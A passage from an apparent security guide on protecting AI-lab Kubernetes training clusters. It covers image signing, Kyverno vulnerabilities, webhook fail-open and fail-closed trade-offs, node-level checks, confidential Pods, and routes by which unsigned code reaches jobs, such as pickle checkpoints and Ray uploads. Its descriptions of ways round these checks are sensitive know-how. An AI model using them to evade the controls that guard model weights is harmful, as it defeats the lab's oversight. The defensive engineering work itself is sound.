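Large clusters often download images from registry mirrors, which are copies closer to the nodes. A digest works with any mirror, but someone has to copy the signatures there, and some verifiers also check that the repository name inside the signature matches the name in the Pod. Kubernetes explained in 2023 that the names didn't match for its own images because its publishing tool had signed them under the name of an underlying server in Asia instead of `registry.k8s.io`, the name that users type. Later releases of the tool sign under the public name.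 A lab should likewise sign images under the name that appears in its job specifications.

### Two defects in Kyverno

Pinning protects a job only if the webhook pins the digest it verified. Two defects in Kyverno could cause it to pin a digest it had not verified. To exploit either one, an attacker had to control what a registry sent to Kyverno but needed no permissions in the cluster.

The first, CVE-2022-47633, was a check-to-use gap in Kyverno. According to Kyverno (2022), version 1.8.3 introduced a second request to the registry for the same tag. A malicious registry could return a signed image's digest for the first request and an unsigned image's digest for the second. The unsigned image could then run in a cluster whose policy allowed only signed images. Ben Hirschberg of the security company ARMO reported the defect on December 14, 2022, and Kyverno released the fix in version 1.8.5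 a week later. *CVE-2022-47633 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4 as affected.

Kyverno also advised users to accept images only from trusted registries. This stops a researcher's job from directing Kyverno to an attacker's server, but it doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a trusted registry, which is the other way Kyverno said the attack could be carried out.

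Naming images by digest helps because a digest can't be moved to a different image, but software still has to check that it received what it requested. Kyverno failed to do this in CVE-2023-47630, a defect found in an audit by the security company Ada Logics. *Kyverno 2023 Security Audit Report* (Korczynski and Korczynski, 2023) explains that Kyverno could request the description of an image by its digest and accept a reply describing a different image. A rule that copied the digest from the reply into the Pod would then pin the attacker's image.

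The auditors rated the defect high in severity but found that it affected few users. A cluster was exposed only if its users named images by digest and its rules relied on the digest in the registry's reply. NVD's *CVE-2023-47630 Detail* lists 1.10.5 as the patched version, with no known workaround and no evidence of exploitation. It also says that users who pull images by digest from trusted registries are not affected. That exemption is not very reassuring, because the attacker must first compromise a registry that the victim uses, and the victim may trust that registry.

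Both versions are long out of date, but a policy engine should still validate everything a registry sends it, as the audit advised. The defects also show that pinning doesn't help once the wrong digest is in the Pod, because the node downloads exactly that image and the hash matches. The node would have to check the signature itself to catch this.

### Checking again on the node

CRI-O checks signatures when it pulls an image, independently of the admission webhook. Since version 1.28, it can use a different file of trusted signers for each namespace, with a general file for the rest. In the design described in a 2023 Kubernetes post, a namespace with loose rules could pull an unsigned image, and a Pod from a strict namespace could then use the copy on that node without a new check. To prevent this, CRI-O would also have to check signatures when it creates a container, according to the post.

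Containerd, the other common container runtime, lets operators supply their own checking programs. Before pulling an image, it gives each program the image's name and the digest the registry returned, and it proceeds only if every program approves. This puts the lookup and the check in the same place. However, according to containerd's *Image Verification*, containerd allows every image if the folder of programs is empty or missing. Operators can also limit how many programs run, in which case containerd skips the last ones alphabetically. A faulty node update could therefore turn off the check without any error, so a lab should regularly test that each node refuses an unsigned image.

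Kubernetes couldn't use these programs when they first appeared in containerd 2.0, as Karp noted in *containerd 2.0 KubeCon NA 2024* (2024). Version 2.1 changed how containerd handles Kubernetes' image pulls, which laid the groundwork for Kubernetes to use them, with some limitations, according to Karp's *Hello containerd 2.1* (2025). Talos Linux, an operating system for Kubernetes nodes, has signature rules built in. Sidero Labs' *ImageVerificationConfig* shows a rule that names an image pattern, an issuer and a subject, much like the admission rules.

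A newer plugin checks images at container creation, so it covers images already on a node's disk, including those pulled before the lab had any rules. It also covers containers that never went through the API server. The plugin uses the Node Resource Interface (NRI), which lets both CRI-O and containerd call outside programs before they start a container. CNCF's *Runtime supply chain verification using the Node Resource Interface (NRI)* (2026) describes how the plugin looks up the image's digest, fetches its attestations and checks its provenance against the namespace's policy. The plugin can also accept a signed summary from a trusted verifier.

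The plugin does nothing until an operator turns it on. By default, if it can't reach the registry, it logs a warning and lets the container start. After repeated failures it stops trying for a while, so images it has never checked can start unverified even after the registry recovers. A stricter setting refuses unverified images, so a registry outage stops new jobs. The plugin doesn't yet support Notation signatures. It also doesn't yet support clusters that are cut off from outside networks, so some of the labs with the most to protect can't use it.

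Node checks also take more work to run than admission checks. Every node needs the current policy, the trusted root and access to the registry. A few admission webhooks can reuse cached results for a whole run, but 2,000 nodes with separate caches each have to fetch the evidence at least once. Signed summaries reduce the work per node, but every node still has to do it. A node check can refuse a container only after the job has waited in the queue and been given GPUs, and in a large run, one refused container can leave thousands of other GPUs idle. It makes sense to keep the admission check so that researchers learn about mistakes early, and to add a node check for the namespaces that can read valuable weights.

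None of these checks works against someone with root access to the node, who can stop the plugin or edit its policy. A job with `privileged: true` has nearly the same access, so the rules on job specifications also protect the node's own check.

### Checks inside a hardware-protected Pod

Confidential computing is meant to protect a job even from the machine's administrators. The processor runs the job in a virtual machine with encrypted memory. It also hashes the software that the virtual machine boots. This hash is called a measurement, and the processor signs a report containing it. A remote service can check the report before sending the job any secrets.

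Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, apply this to Kubernetes. By default, their design gives each Pod its own confidential virtual machine. The measurement covers the boot software but not the container image, because the Pod downloads the image after it boots. An accurate hardware report could therefore come from a Pod that is about to run anything. C8s has three ways to deal with this:

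1. **A measured list of digests.** The Pod's configuration lists the images it may pull, and the measurement covers that configuration. A valid report then proves that the Pod can run only those images. This is the strongest guarantee, but every change to the list requires a new configuration and a new expected measurement.
2. **A customer's signing key.** The configuration contains a public key instead of a list. The customer signs image digests with a tool such as Cosign, and a program inside the Pod checks each image before accepting it. New images need only a signature.
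3. **Encrypted images.** A key service releases the image's decryption key only to Pods with an approved measurement. This keeps the image's contents secret but doesn't prove which image is running, so it complements the other two.

Only the signing key looks practical for researchers who rebuild images all day, though it has the same weakness as any long-lived signing key. The measured list would suit a small set of stable images that handle the most sensitive weights.

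C8s can also encrypt the model weights and release the key only to a Pod with an approved measurement and an approved image. This is an advantage over an ordinary admission check, because if someone gets a Pod past the API server's rules, the Pod may start, but it receives only encrypted weights.

C8s can instead protect a whole node as one virtual machine and use an NRI plugin to compare each image's digest with a signed list. Asad and colleagues consider this attractive for training by a single organization, because Pods start faster and can share GPUs. Only the Linux kernel then separates Pods on the same node, as on an ordinary cluster.

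The paper has no benchmarks or attack tests. Asad and colleagues, who work for the company developing C8s, estimate that a separate virtual machine adds a few hundred megabytes of memory per Pod, and that renting one from a cloud provider adds tens of seconds to each start. Both are small for a training job that runs for days. Training speed is the larger unknown. C8s encrypts traffic between Pods by redirecting their TCP connections, but large runs mostly exchange data over RDMA, which would need separate protection.

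The first two image checks were in use for only "a small number of workloads" in April 2026, and replacing signing keys without disturbing running Pods was still an open problem. The design does not try to defend against attackers who can physically tamper with running hardware. Researchers have used such tampering to break this kind of memory protection, so a lab would still have to trust the people who can open its servers.

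## How can the admission check fail or be skipped?

A Pod can start unchecked if the policy engine is down, no rule covers the Pod, someone has changed the rules, or the engine has a defect.

### When the policy engine is down

If a webhook doesn't respond in time, the API server follows the webhook's failure policy. It rejects the request if the policy is `Fail` (failing closed) and continues as if the webhook had approved it if the policy is `Ignore` (failing open).

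Kubernetes sets a webhook's failure policy to `Fail` and its timeout to 10 seconds by default. Kyverno's *Policy Settings* also gives `Fail` as the default, but Gatekeeper installs with `Ignore`. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* explains that its rules are not enforced while the webhook is unreachable, and that the periodic audit is expected to find any violations admitted during that time. Red Hat's manual for more recent versions also gives `Ignore` as the default. A lab using Gatekeeper with this default could therefore write a correct signature rule and still have no admission check during an outage.

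Kyverno's `Ignore` setting covers failed calls to image registries as well as outages. According to the Kyverno project, this is useful when the registry is briefly down and the nodes already have the image. But if the call fails because Kyverno's own password has expired, the nodes could still download images that Kyverno had not checked.

The choice is hardest for a large training run. Suppose a run has 2,000 Pods with eight GPUs each, and one node fails while the policy engine is down for 20 minutes. The Job controller requests a replacement Pod, and the other 1,999 Pods can't continue without it. If the webhook fails closed, it blocks the replacement and up to 16,000 GPUs sit idle for 20 minutes, which is about 5,300 GPU-hours, or $16,000 at $3 an hour. If the run loses a node every three hours on average, only about one in ten 20-minute outages will coincide with a node failure.

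If the webhook fails open, the run resumes at once, but the cluster also admits everything else submitted during those 20 minutes without checking it. An insider could start an unsigned image under `finetune-runner`, and the Pod would keep running after the engine recovered. Someone who can crash or overload the engine could cause the outage themselves. A restart can also overload the engine without an attacker, because some training software recreates all 2,000 Pods when one fails.

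*Fail Open Mitigation*, by Styra, the company that created OPA, advises against failing closed for webhooks that apply to all resources, and suggests using Styra's monitoring product to find what got through. Failing open is reasonable where an administrator can delete a bad Pod before it does much harm. It is unsuitable for namespaces that can read valuable weights, because deleting the Pod doesn't undo a theft. For those namespaces, the webhook should fail closed, with several copies of the engine running on separate machines.

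Failing closed can also stop the cluster from repairing itself. Kyverno's *Troubleshooting* describes clusters that appear broken because every Kyverno Pod is down and the API server keeps waiting for a response. This usually happens only if an administrator has removed the default exemption for Kyverno's own namespace, or if the rules cover system namespaces. In *Cluster Restart Issues w/Kyverno Installed*, on a Microsoft support site, a user reports that other programs failed after a restart because Kyverno wasn't running yet. The user could fix this by deleting the webhook configuration or prevent it by switching to `Ignore`.

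Kyverno's recovery instructions begin with deleting the webhook configurations. This gets the cluster working again, but the cluster doesn't check signatures until Kyverno restores its webhooks. Administrators should block new jobs in sensitive namespaces until then.

A lab can avoid most of this trade-off by checking images in advance. The replacement Pod normally uses the same image digest as the rest of the run. If the API server compares digests with a stored list of approved ones, as described earlier for ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, the run can restart while the signature verifier is down, and only new images have to wait for the verifier to recover.

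### Pods that no rule covers

Most clusters exempt some namespaces so that essential system programs can always start. An unsigned image can run unchecked in an exempt namespace, so only administrators and the system's own controllers should be able to create Pods there. Gatekeeper can also exempt a namespace by its label. The sample configuration in HPE's *Troubleshooting OPA Gatekeeper* skips namespaces labeled `admission.gatekeeper.sh/ignore`. Gatekeeper normally refuses this label on namespaces that an administrator hasn't listed in its settings, but this protection also relies on a webhook, so deleting the webhook configuration removes it.

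A rule applies only to the object types and operations it lists. If it covers creating Pods but not updating them, someone can submit an approved image and replace it later. A rule for `pods` also doesn't cover `pods/ephemeralcontainers`, the separate request that adds a debugging container.

By default, the Kubernetes 1.37 API server no longer sends webhooks six types of request used to check identities and permissions. The design document *KEP-5793* lists them. A faulty webhook on these requests could lock everyone out of the cluster. The change doesn't affect image checks because none of the six types starts a container, but a webhook that a lab used to monitor permission checks will stop receiving them. Kubernetes warns about webhook rules that name one of these types, but not about rules that use a wildcard. Administrators can restore the old behavior for about a year.

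Admission checks can't stop static Pods. The kubelet starts these Pods from files on its node, usually to run parts of Kubernetes, and then asks the API server to create a matching record. The Pod runs even if an admission rule refuses that record. A static Pod can't use a service account such as `finetune-runner`, but it can run with root privileges and read the files of other jobs on the node. Administrators should turn off static Pods on GPU nodes that don't need them and, on other nodes, restrict who can write to the folder that holds the static Pod files. The node-level image check described in the previous section can also cover static Pods.

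Pods that were already running when a rule took effect also stay unchecked. There can be more of these than administrators expect, because most rules are objects stored in the cluster. According to Kubernetes, this leaves a gap between when the API server starts taking requests and when someone creates the rules. The gap can be long when administrators restore a cluster from a backup, so they should scan for Pods that break the rules before giving researchers access again.

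Policy engines can also have built-in exemptions. Before version 1.10, Kyverno skipped objects already marked for deletion to save work, even when a rule was set to block violations. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kyverno/Kyverno package* lists this problem and a 2025 defect in which Kyverno sometimes silently failed to apply rules that select namespaces by label.

### People who can change the rules

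Anyone who can edit the policies, the webhook configuration or the list of exemptions can turn the check off. They can also narrow a rule so that it still refuses most bad jobs, which is harder to notice than deleting it.

Exemptions are easy to overlook. Kyverno stores them as objects called PolicyExceptions. An advisory republished by CIRCL (2024), Luxembourg's computer emergency response center, describes a cluster where an ordinary user could exempt a namespace from the ban on privileged containers and then take over a node. Kyverno has turned exceptions off by default since version 1.13. An administrator who turns them on should accept them only from a namespace that researchers can't write to.

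Separation of duties means that the people who run jobs can't change the rules, and no one can change them alone. A lab can keep its policies in a source repository, require the security team to approve each change, and let only a deployment program apply the policies. The repository needs the same protection as the training code, because an unreviewed policy change can let in unreviewed code wherever the policy applies.

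However, a cluster administrator can usually bypass the deployment program and delete a policy directly. Kubernetes permissions can only grant rights, so no permission rule can take this one away. Ordinary admission rules can't prevent the deletion either, because the API server doesn't apply them to changes in admission policies and webhook configurations. It exempts these changes so that a faulty webhook can't block its own removal.

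Manifest-based admission control, which uses the policy files mentioned earlier, is meant to solve this. According to Kubernetes' *Manifest-Based Admission Control*, no one can see or change these policies through the API, but an administrator can still fix a faulty one by editing its file. The feature entered alpha in version 1.36 and, according to Kubernetes, beta in version 1.37, where it is available by default but does nothing until an administrator provides the files. It will still be in beta in version 1.38, which Kubernetes has scheduled for December 16, 2026.

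This policy, adapted from the Kubernetes example, protects every admission rule that carries a certain label:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-image-rules.static.k8s.io
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["admissionregistration.k8s.io"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
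      resources: ["*"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      oldObject.metadata.?labels[?'lab.example/protected'].orValue('')
        != 'true'
    message: "Change this rule through the policy repository."
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-image-rules-binding.static.k8s.io
spec:
  policyName: protect-image-rules.static.k8s.io
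  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The expression checks the object as it was before the change, so no one can bypass the policy by removing the label first and then editing the rule. As written, the policy also blocks the deployment program, so that program's account needs an exception.

The policy protects Kubernetes' own admission objects but not Kyverno's policies and exceptions or Gatekeeper's templates and constraints. If someone deleted the `signed-by-build-workflow` policy, Kyverno would keep running without checking signatures. A lab should add these object types to the rule and, for exceptions, make it cover creation too. If the lab labels Kyverno's webhook configurations as protected, it also has to exempt Kyverno's account, because Kyverno updates them itself. The rule would then block the recovery procedure described above, so administrators need a tested way to lift it in an emergency.

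Policies loaded from files must work before the rest of the cluster does, so they can't read a list of approved digests stored in the cluster. For the same reason, a webhook configured in a file needs a fixed web address instead of an internal service name. Each API server loads its own files, so three servers can end up with three different sets of rules. An invalid file prevents a server from starting, but if someone introduces the error while the server is running, it keeps using the last valid version and logs the problem.

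According to the Kubernetes project, the feature can guarantee that a cluster administrator won't remove the baseline policies, but this holds only if the administrator can't access the API server's disk. The Kubernetes example policy that bans privileged containers exempts the `kube-system` namespace, so a privileged Pod in that namespace could change the policy files if it ran on the same machine as the API server. A lab that wants to keep cluster administrators from changing these files should have a different team manage the API server machines and limit privileged Pods on them to known system images. On a cloud provider's managed service, customers usually can't add files to the API server.

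### Defects in the policy engine

The engine may misapply even correct rules. OSV's *CVE-2025-29778* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, describes a defect in how Kyverno checked keyless signatures. An administrator can specify the expected signer exactly or as a pattern, for example to accept several branches. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-29778*, Kyverno compared only the exact fields and ignored the patterns. A rule that relied on patterns alone would accept a signature from any GitHub user.

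The advisory rates this medium severity, 5.8 out of 10. That seems too low for a training cluster, because anyone who could write to the lab's registry could have run an image signed under their own name. The version data lists 1.13.0 through 1.13.5 as affected and 1.13.6 as fixed.

Several more recent defects involve Kyverno's own permissions. Kyverno lets people write policies that apply only to their namespace, and these policies can include lookups of other objects in the cluster. In one defect, which had a severity score of 9.9, Kyverno did these lookups under its own account without checking that they stayed inside the namespace. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026), a policy's author could read other namespaces' data and, depending on Kyverno's permissions, create rules for the whole cluster.

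Bugwadia (2026), in *Kyverno Security Advisory*, explains that a default installation let every namespace administrator write these policies. The default installation did not give Kyverno access to Secrets, but many operators add that permission. The advisory's workaround for anyone who couldn't upgrade was to stop letting namespace administrators write policies.

The first fix was incomplete. OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* describes the same problem in a different kind of lookup, which could still read ConfigMaps in any namespace. In July, Kyverno disclosed another, similar flaw. *Critical Kyverno Vulnerability* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a policy for one namespace could create objects in any other, including a grant of full administrator rights to the policy's author. Sharma recommends treating permission to write these policies as nearly equivalent to full control of the cluster.

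CVE-2026-4789 involved network access rather than Kubernetes permissions. Policies could make Kyverno's Pod send web requests to any address and show the response in the message that refuses a job. CERT Coordination Center's *Kyverno is vulnerable to server-side request forgery (SSRF)* (2026) warns that Kyverno can often reach internal services and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can provide credentials. The center couldn't reach Kyverno's developers and knew of no patch when it published the warning on March 30. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4789* (2026) gives 1.17.0 as the fixed version, but *CVE-2026-4789* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists 1.17.1 as still affected. A lab should be running a version later than 1.17.1, so it doesn't need to resolve this disagreement.

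OSV's *CVE-2026-23881* (2026) describes an attack in which a policy's author could make Kyverno use so much memory that it crashed. Such a crash stops new jobs in a cluster that fails closed and turns off the check in one that fails open. According to Bugwadia, the fix limits the data a policy can accumulate to two megabytes by default.

| Defect | What a policy author could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
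| CVE-2025-29778 | Nothing extra; Kyverno ignored patterns for the signer | 1.13.6 |
| CVE-2026-22039 | Use Kyverno's permissions outside their namespace | 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 |
| CVE-2026-23881 | Crash Kyverno | 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 |
| CVE-2026-4789 | Send requests to internal services | 1.17.0 according to GitLab, but sources conflict |
| CVE-2026-41068 | Read ConfigMaps in other namespaces | 1.17.2 |
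| CVE-2026-54523 (July 2026) | Create objects in other namespaces | 1.18.2 |

A policy engine is an attractive target because it can read and change requests from the whole cluster, and the API server accepts its decisions. Another defect on GitLab's list caused Kyverno to attach its own account token to requests it sent to outside servers. Kyverno's account can change webhook configurations, so someone who stole the token could turn off the checks or redirect them.

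Most of these flaws matter only if an attacker can write policies, and researchers rarely need to. A lab should let only the team that maintains the rules write them, even for a single namespace. It should also remove the engine's unused permissions and let it connect only to the API server, the registry and the signature services. ValidatingAdmissionPolicy gives an attacker less to exploit because it has no account to steal and can't make network requests. This is another reason to check signatures outside the cluster and let the API server compare digests.

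### Testing that the check still works

Audit scans find objects in the cluster that break the current rules. Kyverno runs them by default, and Gatekeeper audits periodically. But the scans miss a Pod that copies a model and is deleted before the next scan. A lab can fill this gap by recording every new Pod in the API server's audit log and comparing its image digests with the approved ones.

Scans also can't show whether the cluster would refuse a bad job today. For that, the lab has to submit one. Kubernetes has a dry-run mode, in which a request goes through admission but the API server doesn't store the result, so nothing starts even if the check is broken. A scheduled program could try these Pods in every namespace that can read model weights:

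| Trial Pod | Problem it reveals if the result is wrong |
|---|---|
| An unsigned image from the lab's registry | The signature check is off or failing open |
| An image signed by a different repository | The check ignores the signer, as in CVE-2025-29778 |
| An unsigned image in an init container | The rule covers only main containers |
| A signed debugging image under `finetune-runner` | The rule that ties the account to its image is missing |
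| The signed `train` image with its normal settings | The rules refuse legitimate work |

The API server should refuse the first four trials and accept the last. The program also has to check the reason for each refusal, because even without a signature check, the API server would refuse a Pod that exceeds the namespace's GPU quota. If some policies come from files, the program should send the trials to each API server separately. The account that runs the tests needs permission to create Pods, so another rule should refuse any request from that account that isn't a dry run.

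Hourly trials can miss a rule that someone turns off for ten minutes, so the lab also needs immediate alerts for changes to policies, webhook configurations, exceptions, namespace labels and the engine's own Pods. These alerts should go to people who can't make those changes themselves. Kubernetes also provides a count of requests that got through because a webhook failed, and a hash of each API server's policy files. The lab should set alerts for when the count rises in a cluster that contains a sensitive namespace, or when the hashes differ between servers for more than a few minutes.

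## How does other code get into a job with a signed image?

A training image often contains only the operating system, Python, PyTorch and the GPU libraries, while the experiment's code is supplied separately. The fine-tuning job runs `/shared/finetune.py`, which is outside the image, so the image can pass every signature and provenance check no matter what the script contains.

Toolmakers recommend this split because it is fast. Trainy's *file mounts*, a guide to a commercial GPU cluster product, says users can rebuild the image for every change, check out a Git branch inside the job, or copy files in. It says rebuilding is often slow because deep learning images are so large, and explains only the other two options. OpenTeams' *worker environments* recommends putting PyTorch and other heavy software in a base image and adding faster-changing code at run time. Ray's *Environment Dependencies*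 advises using container images in production and installing dependencies at run time during development. Most work on a research cluster is development, so a signature check there mainly covers the part of the job that changes least.

### The routes and what an admission check can see

| Route | What an admission check sees | What brings it under control |
|---|---|---|
| Changed command or arguments | The full text | A fixed command for each sensitive account |
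| Environment variables | Names and literal values, but not values from a Secret or ConfigMap | A list of permitted variables |
| Repository cloned at start | The address, if it is in the command | A full commit hash, checked at start |
| Packages installed at start | The install command, if it is in the specification | An internal mirror and a lock file with hashes |
| Script on a shared file system | The path | Code in the image or in a signed read-only volume |
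| Directory uploaded by Ray or SkyPilot | Settings in a RayJob, but not uploads to a running cluster | Signed code, and no direct access to the running cluster |
| Notebook | The notebook server's image | An account that can't read valuable weights |
| Configuration file that names functions | The file's path, at most | A file shipped with the code, and a list of functions it may name |
| Checkpoint in pickle format | The storage address, if it is in the arguments | A safe file format, plus a signature |
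| Model repository that ships code | Usually nothing | An internal copy with reviewed code |
| Kernels compiled at run time | Nothing | Reviewed source and a private cache |
| Code written by an AI agent | Nothing | A separate sandbox without weights |

The command is the easiest of these to check. According to Kubernetes' *Define a Command and Arguments for a Container*, a Pod's command and arguments override the image's defaults, and no one can change them after the Pod is created. If a Pod sets only arguments, the image's default command runs with them. An image whose default command is `python` will run any script the researcher names in the arguments, so a rule has to check both the command and the arguments.

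Configuration files are harder to control because they look like data. With Hydra, a popular configuration library, a file can name a Python function, which Hydra then imports and calls. An unreviewed file can therefore change what runs, even if the reviewed code is harmless. It is safer for the program to accept short names such as `adamw` and look them up in a list in the reviewed code.

Some models need Python code that their publishers keep in the same repository as the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code if the researcher sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Unless the researcher also gives a commit hash as the `revision`, the library uses the repository's current version, so the same job can run different code later. A lab can review the code once, copy it into its own image and leave `trust_remote_code` off.

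PyTorch's compiler and Triton, a language for GPU programs, generate and compile new code while a job runs and cache the results to save time. If several users share the cache directory, one of them could replace a compiled file that another's job will load, so each job should have its own cache in scratch space.

### Uploads through Ray and SkyPilot

Ray's on-the-fly set-up is called a runtime environment. It can include a local directory of up to 500 mebibytes, a zip file of any size from a web or storage address, Python packages, environment variables and a different program for starting the workers. An experimental option runs a worker in a different container image. That image doesn't appear in the Pod's list of containers, so the signature rule doesn't cover it.

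A researcher can put these settings in a RayJob, a Kubernetes object, where an admission rule can check and reject them. But the researcher can also submit a job directly to Ray's own job server or set the environment inside the script. Neither method sends the settings through the Kubernetes API server, and AWS documents both the command-line and script methods for its HyperPod training clusters. Even when the settings are restricted in a RayJob, an individual task can override the job's packages and modules with its own, according to Ray.

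SkyPilot is a tool for running AI jobs on different clouds and clusters. It copies a local directory or clones a Git repository each time someone runs `sky launch` or `sky exec`, according to SkyPilot's *Syncing Code, Git, and Files*. The `sky exec` command sends a new task to machines that are already running, so on Kubernetes, new code can run in a Pod that the API server admitted days earlier.

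For accounts that can read valuable weights, a lab should block researchers from connecting directly to running clusters and accept only jobs whose code is already signed. It should also limit which other servers a job can connect to, because even a signed script could otherwise download and run other code.

### Putting a hash of the code in the job specification

A lab can keep code outside the image and still fix exactly which version runs. The job specification names the code by its hash, and a small launcher in the signed image checks it:

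```yaml
command: ["/usr/local/bin/run-verified"]
args:
- --code=s3://lab-code/finetune.tar
- --sha256=91ac04...
- finetune.py
```

1. The researcher's submission tool packs the code into an archive, uploads it and writes its hash into the specification.
2. An admission rule requires this launcher as the command and refuses a job without a hash.
3. The launcher downloads the archive to scratch space inside the container and hashes that copy. It stops if the hash differs.
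4. It unpacks the same copy and starts the script.

In step 3, the launcher must hash the copy it is going to run. If it hashed a file on shared storage and Python then read the file again, someone could change the file in between, just as an attacker can move an image tag after the signature check.

The hash doesn't show that anyone approved the code. For sensitive accounts, the lab's verifier could check the archive's source and whether it was reviewed, then add its hash to a stored list, as it can for images. Ordinary experiments could run without approval, and the lab would still have a record of exactly what ran as long as it keeps the archives.

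Teams that clone from Git can use a full commit hash instead. The launcher should also confirm that the commit is in the protected branch's history, because GitHub stores a repository and its forks together and may deliver a commit from someone's private fork through the official repository's address.

### Adding a thin code layer to a signed base image

If the code is in the image, the existing signature and provenance checks cover it. A researcher doesn't have to rebuild PyTorch to do this:

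```dockerfile
FROM registry.lab.example/train-base@sha256:c20f5d...
COPY finetune/ /app/
```

Builders and nodes transfer only missing layers. If the base image is 15 gigabytes and the code is two megabytes, they transfer about two megabytes for each new version once the base image is in place. This removes most of the delay that Trainy describes, although every edit still needs a build and a signature.

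The recipe above only copies files. A builder that allows nothing else is safer as well as faster, because no package's installation script can run during the build. The builder should also copy files only into `/app`, because a layer can replace files from the layers below it, and an unrestricted code layer could substitute its own version of PyTorch. The builder should record the base image's digest in the provenance so that the verifier can compare it with a list of approved bases.

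### Mounting signed code as a read-only volume

Kubernetes can also mount one image inside a container that runs another, as an image volume. Following the example in Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*, the fine-tuning job could mount its code like this:

```yaml
containers:
- name: trainer
  image: registry.lab.example/train@sha256:4be1c7...
  command: ["python", "/code/finetune.py"]
  volumeMounts:
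  - name: code
    mountPath: /code
volumes:
- name: code
  image:
    reference: registry.lab.example/finetune-code@sha256:a81d3e...
```

The code now has its own digest, signature and provenance, and the job can't modify it. A team can update the code without changing the large image, or use the same code with several base images.

The volume is read-only and has the `noexec` option, which stops Linux from starting programs directly from it (Kubernetes, 2024). The script still runs, because Linux starts Python from the main image and Python reads the script. Linux also won't load compiled libraries from a `noexec` volume, so packages that contain them have to go in the main image. Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the feature's design document, describes non-runnable content as a way to reduce risk, but the reduction is small for Python code.

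The design document also warns that existing webhooks need updating to check images mounted as volumes. The registry and digest rule shown earlier would miss them until someone added this to its list of images:

```yaml
      + object.spec.?volumes.orValue([])
          .filter(v, has(v.image)).map(v, v.image.reference)
```

The signature rule needs the same coverage, and an unsigned code volume is worth adding to the scheduled trials. The rule for `finetune-runner` blocks all image volumes, so it would need an exception for the `finetune-code` repository. That exception should allow only one mount path, because a volume mounted over Python's library folder would replace the libraries in the signed image.

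Monitoring has a similar gap, because a Pod's status has listed the digests of its container images but not those of its image volumes. Kubernetes' *KEP-5365* (2025) adds the missing digests, as an alpha feature in version 1.36 and by default in version 1.38. Until then, a lab can read these digests from the specification if it requires them there.

### Using an internal package mirror

A job that installs packages when it starts may get a different version each day. A lab can have jobs install from an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of the packages the lab has approved, but this helps only if network rules stop jobs from reaching other package servers. Setting the mirror as the default in the image isn't enough, because Ray lets a job pass its own options to the pip installer, and those options can add another server.

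A lock file should list the exact version and hash of every package. Pip's `--require-hashes` option then rejects anything else. The job should install only prebuilt packages (wheels), because installing from source can run the package's own build code. Even so, a mirror will serve a poisoned package if the lab copied one into it.

Installing packages when building the image is better for sensitive jobs than installing them when each Pod starts. The image's digest then covers them, and a 2,000-Pod run doesn't depend on 2,000 successful installations.

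### Loading checkpoints without running code

Loading a checkpoint can run a program, even though the file looks like it holds only numbers. PyTorch's `torch.save` function uses pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file can make the loader import a function and call it. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* therefore describes models as programs and recommends distributing weights separately from a model's Python code.

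Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded checkpoints with `weights_only=True` by default. This restricts the loader to the functions and types it needs to rebuild tensors, plus any the user adds to an allowlist. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* states that a malicious file might still corrupt memory or crash the job.

In older versions of PyTorch, a malicious checkpoint could get past the `weights_only` restriction, which is meant to stop checkpoints from running code. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw that let a checkpoint run commands in version 2.5.1 and earlier. Version 2.6.0 fixed it, but MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes a different flaw that could corrupt memory and potentially run code in versions before 2.10.0. A lab should therefore refuse images with PyTorch versions older than 2.10.0.

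People can also turn the restriction off. When a checkpoint contains a function that isn't on the list, PyTorch reports that setting `weights_only=False` will probably make it load but can run arbitrary code. A researcher with a deadline may do this anyway. Setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` in the job specification overrides that choice throughout the program, and an admission rule can require jobs to set it. This protects against a malicious checkpoint only if the program itself isn't malicious, because a malicious program can load the file some other way.

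A format without instructions is a better solution. A file in Hugging Face's safetensors format starts with a short text header giving each tensor's name, type, shape and position. The rest is raw numbers, so the loader has nothing to execute. Training settings that don't fit in tensors can go in a JSON file. If an old checkpoint only loads without restrictions, a lab can convert it once, in an isolated job with no network connection or access to other models.

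Scanning pickle files for suspicious contents is a weaker defense. In December 2025, researchers disclosed three critical flaws in the Picklescan scanner that let malicious models through, according to The Hacker News' *PyTorch* page.

### Signing model files

A safe format doesn't show where the weights came from or whether someone altered them. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) format for signing a whole model. The signing tool hashes every file, including weights, settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers for the model. It then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model.

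OMS works with ordinary keys, company certificates and keyless signing through public or private Sigstore. As with images, the verifier has to specify whose signature it expects:

```text
model_signing verify /models/base \
  --signature /models/base.sig \
  --identity "model-release@lab.example" \
  --identity_provider "login.lab.example"
```

IBM's *signature verification* instructions for its Granite models use the same tool and name IBM's signing identity. IBM tells users to first make sure they haven't added, removed or changed any files. A check this strict helps catch a Python file that someone slipped into a model's folder.

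The admission webhook shouldn't do this check, because the verifier has to read the entire model. Reading a two-terabyte model at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. The launcher could do the check instead. The manifest lists each file separately, so a lab could write a verifier that lets each node check only the files it loads.

A signed pickle file can still run malicious code when a job loads it. A training job saves checkpoints throughout its run and would have to sign them under its own identity. An attacker who controlled that job could sign a checkpoint that runs code in the next job to load it. A lab should therefore require a safe format for its own checkpoints as well as for downloaded ones.

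### Why an allowlist that admits Python admits almost anything

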